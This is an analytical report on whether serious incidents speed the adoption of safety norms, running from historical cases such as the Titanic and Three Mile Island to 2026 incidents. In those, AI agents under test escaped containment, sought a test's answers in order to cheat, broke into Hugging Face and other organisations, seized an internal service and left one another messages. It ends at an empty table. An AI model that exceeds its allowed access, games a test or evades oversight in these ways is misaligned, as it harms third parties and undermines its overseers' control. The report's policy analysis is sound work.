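A weaker claim is that incidents make agreement faster. One counterexample cannot refute this, so testing it requires comparing many cases. Evidence against the claim would be that serious incidents often led to no firm norm within, say, three years, or that countries and industries without an incident moved just as fast as those that had one. Drafts and timetables from before an incident also matter, because if an agency had already planned to publish a rule in October, a disaster in September may have changed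 only how the agency announced it.

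## When other technologies adopted safety norms

Many examples support the view that firm rules wait for a disaster. Ships began to carry lifeboats for everyone after the Titanic sank, and Massachusetts wrote rules for building boilers after a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory. But the responses to disasters varied widely in speed and force. Pipeline operators received a binding order within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, while the lifeboat treaty took almost 21 years to come into force. The response to the first major internet worm imposed no requirements on anyone.

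### The Titanic and the Grover factory

In 1912, British law based the minimum number of lifeboats on a ship's tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons. The Titanic, more than four times that size, carried more boats than the law required, but they had room for only about half the people on board. More than 800 passengers and 688 crew died, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*.

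The US Congress tightened the rules for ships' radios within four months of the Titanic's sinking. In January 1914, 13 nations agreed on the terms of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). According to Trade Only Today, it covered bulkheads, radio, navigation, and lifesaving and firefighting equipment. Passenger ships would have to carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board.

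The First World War broke out, and the 1914 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) never took effect, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements* by IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping. Governments agreed on a second version in 1929, which came into force in 1933. The 1960 version extended many of the measures from passenger ships to cargo ships. The 1974 version made the rules easier to update. According to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless an agreed number of countries object, so governments can no longer hold up a change by doing nothing.

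The rush to add lifeboats may also have led to deaths. In 1915 the excursion steamer Eastland rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton argued in *Eastland* (1995) that the boats and rafts its owners had added because of the reforms after the Titanic made an already unstable ship top-heavy.

Boilers had been exploding for decades before the disaster that people now associate with the American boiler code. More than 2,000 exploded in the United States during the 1880s. Federal law covered steamboat boilers but not factory boilers. By 1885, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers was already considering uniform ways to test boilers, according to the society's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

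On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where more than 400 people worked. *The Grover Disaster* (City of Brockton, 2018) recounts that the boiler tore through the four-storey building, the floors fell on one another and the wreckage burned. Fifty-eight people died. After another boiler explosion at a Massachusetts factory in 1906, the state set up a five-person Board of Boiler Rules. Its short set of rules limited pressure and covered details such as rivets.

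ASME produced the first edition of its national Boiler Code in 1914. Boiler makers wanted one too, because differing state rules made it expensive to sell the same boiler across the country. The code was voluntary until a state wrote it into law, and some states took a very long time. About a century after the Grover explosion, the National Board, which represents boiler inspectors, published an article on South Carolina's new boiler law and "Why it Took so Long". Explosions became much rarer over the century, although better steel and welding also helped.

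### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's own regulator

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Little radiation escaped and nobody died as a direct result, but the accident frightened the country. Nuclear power already had extensive rules and a powerful federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At a later meeting with the NRC, one industry leader said that companies had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

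In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had misread the situation in much the same way. They recovered, but nobody made sure that the staff at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

The electricity companies acted quickly. In April, according to the National Academies, they formed an oversight committee of eight senior executives. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares lessons between them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* reports that they incorporated it before the president's commission on the accident released its final report. The commission, quoted in Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, also concluded that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry had to set and enforce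 its own standards.

INPO has no legal power over its members. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, attributes its influence to the Price-Anderson Act, under which American reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any one of their plants. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. Devanney strongly criticizes the NRC and tends to favor INPO by comparison, but the incentive he describes is real, and every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO.

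Companies without that shared history may be less willing to join. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at membership. However, TerraPower has become the first advanced reactor company to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO made nuclear power. E&E News notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since 1979, but in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the NRC also got new leaders and adopted an action plan based on the 1979 accident, so INPO cannot be responsible for all of the improvement. Reliabilityweb's chart of falling accident rates is weak evidence, because it covers workplace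 safety and starts in 1997.

### The Morris worm and the Colonial Pipeline attack

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, spread across the early internet. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris worm*. William Scherlis, who worked at the US defence research agency DARPA, later told Communications of the ACM that this was the point "when scale overtook trust". A 1986 law already made it a crime to break into computers, but no organisation was responsible for coordinating a response.

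Scherlis and a colleague wrote a memo proposing a permanent team. On 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared, a DARPA official ran into the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to set up the team there. Claims Journal (2015) describes these events and reports that DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December. Its staff would respond to attacks, coordinate research, and find and repair software flaws.

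DARPA could move this fast partly because it asked little of others. It paid for CERT itself, and CERT could advise the owners of insecure computers but not make them fix the problems. Other countries copied the idea, which suggests people found it useful. Attacks still multiplied as the internet grew, and nobody knows how many more would have succeeded without CERT.

In May 2021 criminals got into the business network of Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States, through an old account that had no second sign-in check. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines until the attack and then demanded more. A government audit had criticised its pipeline programme in 2018.

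TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) took effect on 28 May, three weeks after the attack. It required operators that TSA had notified of their critical status to report incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the old guidelines. TSA issued a second directive in July with many technical requirements. An oversight board ratified the second directive on 17 August, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive*.

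Strong objections from operators forced TSA to make the July rules more flexible, according to The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines*. A year later, TSA (2022) issued a new version that prescribed security results instead of the methods for achieving them. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) lists the main duties in a later edition, such as separating networks, controlling access and monitoring continuously.

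CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* reports that TSA has kept both series of directives in force by renewing them. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* reports TSA's estimate that about 100 operators spend a total of 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork, or roughly 800 hours each. There is no public measure of whether pipelines have become harder to attack.

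### The five cases compared

| Event | What existed before | What changed | Delay | Who paid for the change | Binding? | Did safety improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | Lifeboat rules based on tonnage | Lifeboats for everyone, drills, better use of radio | 4 months for US radio rules, 21 months for the treaty text, almost 21 years for a treaty in force | Shipowners, and probably passengers through fares | Yes, under national laws and, from 1933, the treaty | Probably, though the Eastland shows a cost |
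| Grover factory, 1905 | Engineers' guidelines and patchy inspection | State boiler rules, then a national code | About 2 years for Massachusetts, 9 for the code | Boiler makers and owners | Only where a state adopted the rules | Yes, with help from better materials |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Detailed federal regulation | INPO's inspections and shared lessons | Less than 9 months | Electricity companies, and probably their customers | Not in law, but insurance makes it hard to refuse | Probably, but the NRC changed too |
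| Morris worm, 1988 | A criminal law, but no response team | CERT | 12 days to agree, 34 to announce | The federal government | No | Better coordination, unknown effect on attacks |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Voluntary guidelines | Reporting duties, then technical requirements | 3 weeks, then about 11 weeks | Pipeline operators | Yes | Unknown |

Even the famous examples of rules that followed disasters don't all count as firm norms, if a firm norm must carry a penalty and arrive within three years of the incident. The US radio rules, the Massachusetts boiler rules and the pipeline directives meet both conditions. CERT doesn't, and INPO does only if losing insurance counts as a penalty.

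The speed of each response was more closely related to how much consent and money it needed from others than to how many people died. DARPA could fund CERT without anyone else's consent, whereas SOLAS needed the consent of many governments and money from every shipowner. The pipeline rules came much sooner after the Colonial attack than SOLAS did after the Titanic sank, although nobody died in the attack and more than 1,500 people died on the ship.

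### Norms that came before a disaster

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist who had agreed to the experiment drove it on a highway. Nobody was hurt, but Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. University researchers had demonstrated similar weaknesses in 2010 and 2011 without naming the model, and got much less reaction. The Jeep experiment was apparently harder to ignore because it involved a named car on a public road.

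The recall fixed one flaw, but general rules took longer. Two US senators introduced a car cybersecurity bill that never passed, and the federal road safety agency published voluntary guidance in 2016. A United Nations body adopted a binding regulation in 2020, which the European Union applied to new types of vehicle from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. A manufacturer that cannot show it manages cyber risks may not sell its cars in the EU. Regulators adopted these rules without a prior disaster. The hack was only one reason for them, since cars were becoming more connected and regulators would probably have addressed the subject anyway.

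Biologists acted on even less evidence. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists publicly asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety levels for different kinds of work. The US National Institutes of Health turned much of this into guidelines in 1976. University researchers who ignored the guidelines risked losing their funding, but private companies followed them voluntarily.

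Asilomar is a clear case of agreement without an accident, but it does not show that the agreement prevented one. The feared harms did not appear, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines within a few years as scientists learned more. Agreement was also unusually easy because few laboratories could do the work, most depended on one funder, and little money was yet at stake.

Post-quantum cryptography is a more commercially important example. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and invited everyone to try to break the proposals. Some promising candidates failed, including one that researchers broke in 2022 with an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, before any quantum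 computer could break the existing encryption.

Two things made it possible to act early on the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. Shor had proved that the attack would work, so people could argue only about when the threat would arrive. Spies could also record encrypted messages now and read them decades later, which gave governments a reason not to wait. The new encryption standards are binding on US federal agencies but voluntary for most companies, and replacing old encryption will take many years.

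These cases show that norms can come before a serious incident, but not that early agreement is common, because they too are famous examples and may not be typical.

### A disaster without a comprehensive law

The 2017 breach at Equifax, a company that collects credit histories, seemed to give reformers everything they needed to make their case. Attackers copied the personal data of about 147 million people. The cause was clear: the company had failed to install an available fix for a known flaw. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with Equifax, so they could hardly have protected themselves by going elsewhere.

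After the breach, Congress held hearings and in 2018 made credit freezes free, but it did not pass a comprehensive data-security law. Members had already disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue, and they still disagreed after the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, the agency most directly involved, generally could not fine a company for a first security failure.

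After the breach, Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, New York extended its cybersecurity rules to credit bureaus, and in 2021 the Commission wrote more specific security rules for financial companies. Equifax counts as a success if any new rule qualifies, but not if only acts of Congress do. The Colonial case looks more successful by either measure, mainly because TSA already had the legal power to issue emergency orders.

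### What a list of disasters cannot show

A historian who traces well-known safety rules back to their causes will usually find a disaster. She won't learn how often disasters lead to safety rules, because her sample leaves out the disasters that didn't result in any.

Suppose a group of industries had 100 serious accidents, 20 of which led to firm norms, and adopted another 30 firm norms without any accident. A researcher who collected only rules that followed accidents could have 20 examples and miss the 80 accidents that produced no norm. She might conclude that accidents reliably produce norms, although only 20% of them did, and that norms require accidents, although 30 of the 50 norms came without one.

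*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed that this logical problem also matters in practice. Three highly regarded studies in comparative politics had examined only cases with the outcome of interest. Geddes tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the outcome and reached a different conclusion each time.

Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call it "a commonplace assertion" that new regulatory laws follow crises. They study the American drug law of 1938, which Congress passed after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people. Supporters had introduced an early version in 1933, so the deaths cannot explain the law's origin, though they may explain why it passed when it did.

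In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they chose oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that were typically followed by changes in regulation, because they wanted to know how regulation changes. As possible exceptions, they name Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, which perhaps brought no significant new regulation, and the American programme against acid rain, which began in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

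The five cases in the table are good evidence that an incident can speed up the adoption of a safety norm, and they help explain how. But they don't indicate how likely the next incident is to do so.

### Studies that count the disasters that changed little

The most useful studies begin with a list of disasters and then look for changes in policy. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) did this for floods in Switzerland in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* They identified 13 major floods between 1848 and 2020 and concluded that three, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, led to a fundamental change in how the country manages floods.

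Those three floods caused the most economic damage, from 1.3 to 2.8 billion Swiss francs. Deaths mattered less. A flood in 1910 killed 27 people and affected nearly every canton, but led only to minor legal changes. Media coverage was not decisive either, since the 1987 flood attracted no unusual attention in the newspapers or in parliament. In all three cases, organised groups were already pressing for change. Before the 1868 flood, for example, the Swiss Forestry Association had argued for years, without success, that cutting down forests made floods worse.

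Even three in 13 may be too high. Glaus and colleagues do not count the floods of 1993, 1999 and 2000, partly because the main decision about giving rivers more space had come earlier. Yet the new approach that they link to the 2005 flood was already in the national guideline of 2001. By the same rule, the 2005 flood seems to have confirmed a policy more than caused it, which would leave two in 13.

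Major floods were also frequent enough that a law could follow one by coincidence. Ten of the 13 happened between 1978 and 2014, so almost any Swiss flood law from that period would have come within a few years after one.

A larger study found no general effect of disasters on reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries whose governments had scored their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011 did not improve more than others in the following years, and the relationship was weak and slightly negative. About three quarters of the countries improved their scores, which suggests that much reform happens without an exceptional disaster to prompt it.

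Individual countries differed widely. Chile and Japan both suffered losses several times their 30-year averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale, the second-largest rise in the study, while Japan's did not change, even though its losses included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. This result should be read with care, because a general score for disaster policy can easily miss a reform like the new nuclear regulator Japan set up in 2012. Governments could also overrate themselves, although no money or penalties depended on the scores.

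Cities respond to disasters a little more. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, linked 673 disasters to 3,604 adaptation measures that cities had reported. Disasters had limited influence overall. Cities took more measures against the same kind of disaster when economic losses were larger, but only in countries with stable politics or a civil service that hires on merit. Where disasters were more frequent, cities took fewer measures against other kinds, so a city that flooded often may have been less likely to prepare for a heatwave.

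An Oregon State University study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States, summarised in Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly*, likewise found that some communities changed nothing. Communities adopted policies for future disasters only after a high-impact event, with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration, but such an event did not always lead to new policies. Politics, media coverage and past experience also mattered. Most of the changes were modest, such as tornado shelters and levees. The study did not include communities without a disaster, so it does not show how many of those adopted similar policies anyway.

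Natural disasters are an imperfect comparison for failures of technology, because there is often no company to blame and no product to regulate. Kahn's *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007) offers a closer comparison by examining how members of Congress voted after five environmental disasters, including Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. According to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), an account of the research, Kahn compared votes on 15 bills from the aftermath of these disasters with votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002. On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills that followed a disaster.

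Kahn's result is surprising. It is evidence that a disaster does not by itself win over opponents, but it doesn't show that the disasters made regulation less likely. Bills written after a disaster may be stricter than usual and so attract fewer votes, and some might never have reached a vote without the disaster. Congress did pass major laws on toxic waste sites after Love Canal and on oil spills after the Exxon Valdez.

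A major incident can move policy in the opposite direction from the one reformers expect. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in a state by 15% over the following year. Among the laws that passed, the clear effect was in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, which loosened restrictions. Each side took the shootings as support for the policy it already preferred.

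Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) describe crisis-driven policy change as "neither uniform nor inevitable", and the studies' counts support this. The studies define disasters and policy change differently, so a single percentage would not be meaningful, but none found that a typical disaster leads to a major new norm.

### What the quick cases had in common

In the cases with fast responses, people could understand the cause of the incident, somebody had largely worked out a remedy, and a body had the power or money to impose it. After the Colonial attack, investigators soon knew how the attackers had got in, the voluntary guidelines already described better practice, and the law allowed TSA to issue emergency directives. After the Morris worm, DARPA had the money for a response team and could find experts to run it at a university it already funded.

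These conditions come from cases that succeeded, so they could be another selection effect. The cases that went differently are a partial check. The Equifax breach had a clear cause and a known remedy, but no agency could impose a general rule and Congress could not agree on one. SOLAS had a simple remedy, but no body could impose it on every country, and the treaty stalled when war broke out. South Carolina could have copied the boiler code at any time in the twentieth century but did not. In these cases, the power to impose a rule and the will to use it seem to have been missing more often than technical knowledge.

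The same conditions help explain the norms that came early. The National Institutes of Health could withhold money from biologists who ignored the Asilomar rules. NIST already set encryption standards for federal agencies, but it had no remedy for quantum attacks at the start and spent eight years producing one. If it had waited for a quantum computer to break something important, the damage would have been under way during those eight years.

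History therefore supports preparing for an incident more than waiting for one. The quick cases fit Kingdon's view that an incident mostly helps proposals that already exist, and they suggest that the authority to enforce a proposal must exist too. People who want a norm can work on both beforehand, as the Forestry Association did before the 1868 flood. Preparation also lowers the risk of a hasty rule like the one TSA issued in July 2021 and had to rewrite within a year.

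## The 2026 agent incidents and what followed them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Nobody had told them to. Within weeks, other developers found similar break-ins by their own agents. If serious incidents lead to firm norms, some of those norms should have begun to appear by now.

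### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off safeguards used in its public products. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were trying to cheat by looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face, which they guessed might store them.

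Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

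OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Its staff discovered the connection after an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", and a writer for Fortune (2026) called it "the first significant autonomous AI hack". The break-in involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and the prototype caused most of the damage.

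The break-in followed two months of smaller escapes. On 26 May, agents in a training run got onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this at about the time it happened. Agents had also begun leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the weakness they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

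OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were. The nuclear industry missed a similar warning at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It found one more version from the model family still running on 29 July. OpenAI said the new controls slowed its research.

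OpenAI's longer plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. High-risk tests now have to run in stricter isolation, behind two independent layers of network controls. The company is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it had previously used mostly for internal coding agents. It says many of the training methods in the plan "were in development well before the incident", so the break-in mainly led the company to use existing methods more widely.

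OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection of these behaviours after studying this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next unfamiliar failure. An alert had also gone off on 27 June, and staff let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which may be a more important change than the improved detection.

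### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

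In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of live data.
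- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into an application belonging to another company. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

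Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. That helps explain why the break-ins began, but it is a weaker explanation for why they continued. In all four runs of the first case, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 worked out that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three unplanned cases.

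Anthropic's cases seem to meet the US agencies' definition of a control incident, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The definition requires "uninstructed" actions, and Anthropic had instructed Claude to attack something and had set no limits on where it could look. But an instruction to attack a fictional company implies that real ones are off limits, and the agencies count breaches of implicit limits. Their definition also allows for cases where an agent exploits a configuration mistake that people made.

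Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million such runs would lead to about 43 break-ins. The rate at another company could be much higher or lower, because it depends on how many test machines have an open connection. A failure this rare is easy to miss when staff read only a sample of the records.

### More disclosures, and the delays in telling victims

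Johnson reports that Google, Meta and other developers also said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. Many researchers at the leading companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer, but this was a guess about unexamined records, and most of those escapes may have done no harm.

OpenAI's own review found an earlier case. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems, including the Medicare statistics portal, where it reached public and non-public files. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and elsewhere, says the notice was a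 five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The Australian agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

Thousands of OpenAI agents also took over a German programming website and posted more than 18,000 messages there, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026). This entry in the OECD's incident monitor is an AI-generated summary, so some details may be inaccurate.

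| Victim | When the agent broke in | When the developer noticed | When the victim learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | It detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July |
| Three organisations that Claude entered | From April | 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July, but had not reached one of them by 30 July |
| Australian government | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |

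Developers found two of these intrusions only because they went back through old records after the Hugging Face break-in. The string of announcements from July to September is therefore largely a result of people looking for incidents, and doesn't mean that agents were escaping more often in those months.

### The ten practices of October

The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October are the most detailed official response to the incidents. They follow the usual stages of incident management, and each stage corresponds to something that went wrong over the summer.

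| Stage | Practices | A related failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Anthropic's test machines were online without its knowledge |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Anthropic found an intrusion from April only in July |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | OpenAI's responders let a test continue after the alert of 27 June |
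| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before restarting agents | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Australia waited 84 days to hear about the June intrusion |

Some of the detailed advice fits these events. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to state the limits of a task in the agent's instructions, which Anthropic had failed to do. They recommend restricting agents to intended communication channels, whereas OpenAI's agents had created their own. They also advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, and to have a way to stop an agent quickly.

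The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to depend almost entirely on such systems because the companies' tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also ask senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and recommend independent outside auditors. Johnson notes that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small research groups, including METR, when they could hire established security firms.

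Like the allied agencies' guidance in May, these practices set no thresholds and leave each organisation to write its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents. If the practices had been in force in June, OpenAI's on-call staff could still have rated the alert as minor and carried on.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Practice 8 does cover coordination with victims, and developers are also supposed to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the guidance is voluntary and written for organisations that train, test or deploy agents. If an agent breaks into another organisation, that organisation depends on the developer to notice, find the right person to contact and tell the truth promptly. Anthropic sent notices three days after it found the intrusions,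 and OpenAI took about four weeks in the Australian case. Both would have been free to take longer. Parnes's objection therefore seems fair, at least until a law sets a deadline that covers test incidents like these.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the bills of December

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

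The break-in cannot have prompted the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), although the timing makes the bill look like a response and a news report on Lieu's website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), presents it that way. The bill's text is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models.

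The bill's contents also suggest that it was not drafted in response to the Hugging Face break-in, since it would not have required OpenAI to report that incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cited the break-in as an example of the danger, but it happened during structured testing and so would have been exempt.

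The break-in may still have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill and how much attention it got. Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (6 August 2026) that the continuing hacks made the bill more urgent. This fits Kingdon's account of how events help existing proposals.

Other work in Washington began before July. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that offered binding federal audits of the largest developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI (Your AI Reference, 2026).

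By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three further proposals, which the news site Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways that matter for incidents like those of the summer:

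- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A rule about release might have done little at Hugging Face, where the main model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which is the closest any of the three comes to answering Parnes. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

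The idea behind the liability rule is older than the summer, although the rule itself looks like a product of it. The June draft already included binding oversight of large developers. None of these bills had become law by early December.

### Investigations under existing law

The European Commission's AI Office used existing law, the AI Act, to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, revealed this in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiry as the first real test of the Act's enforcement.

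The Act exempts research, testing and development, so lawyers disagree about whether it applies when an agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, and the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that legislators wrote one in 2024, when few people were thinking about agents breaking out of tests.

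In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales but has not found that either company broke the law.

American authorities have also used powers they already had. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) records that Alabama opened an investigation in the summer. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI says the case has no merit. A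 ruling against the company could do more than several of the bills to establish who pays for an agent's break-in.

### How much the incidents changed

The break-in influenced some responses more than others. To judge its influence on each one, it helps to check whether the work had already started and whether the result would have looked different without the incident.

| Response | Time after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Was the work already under way? | Does it bind developers? |
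|---|---|---|---|
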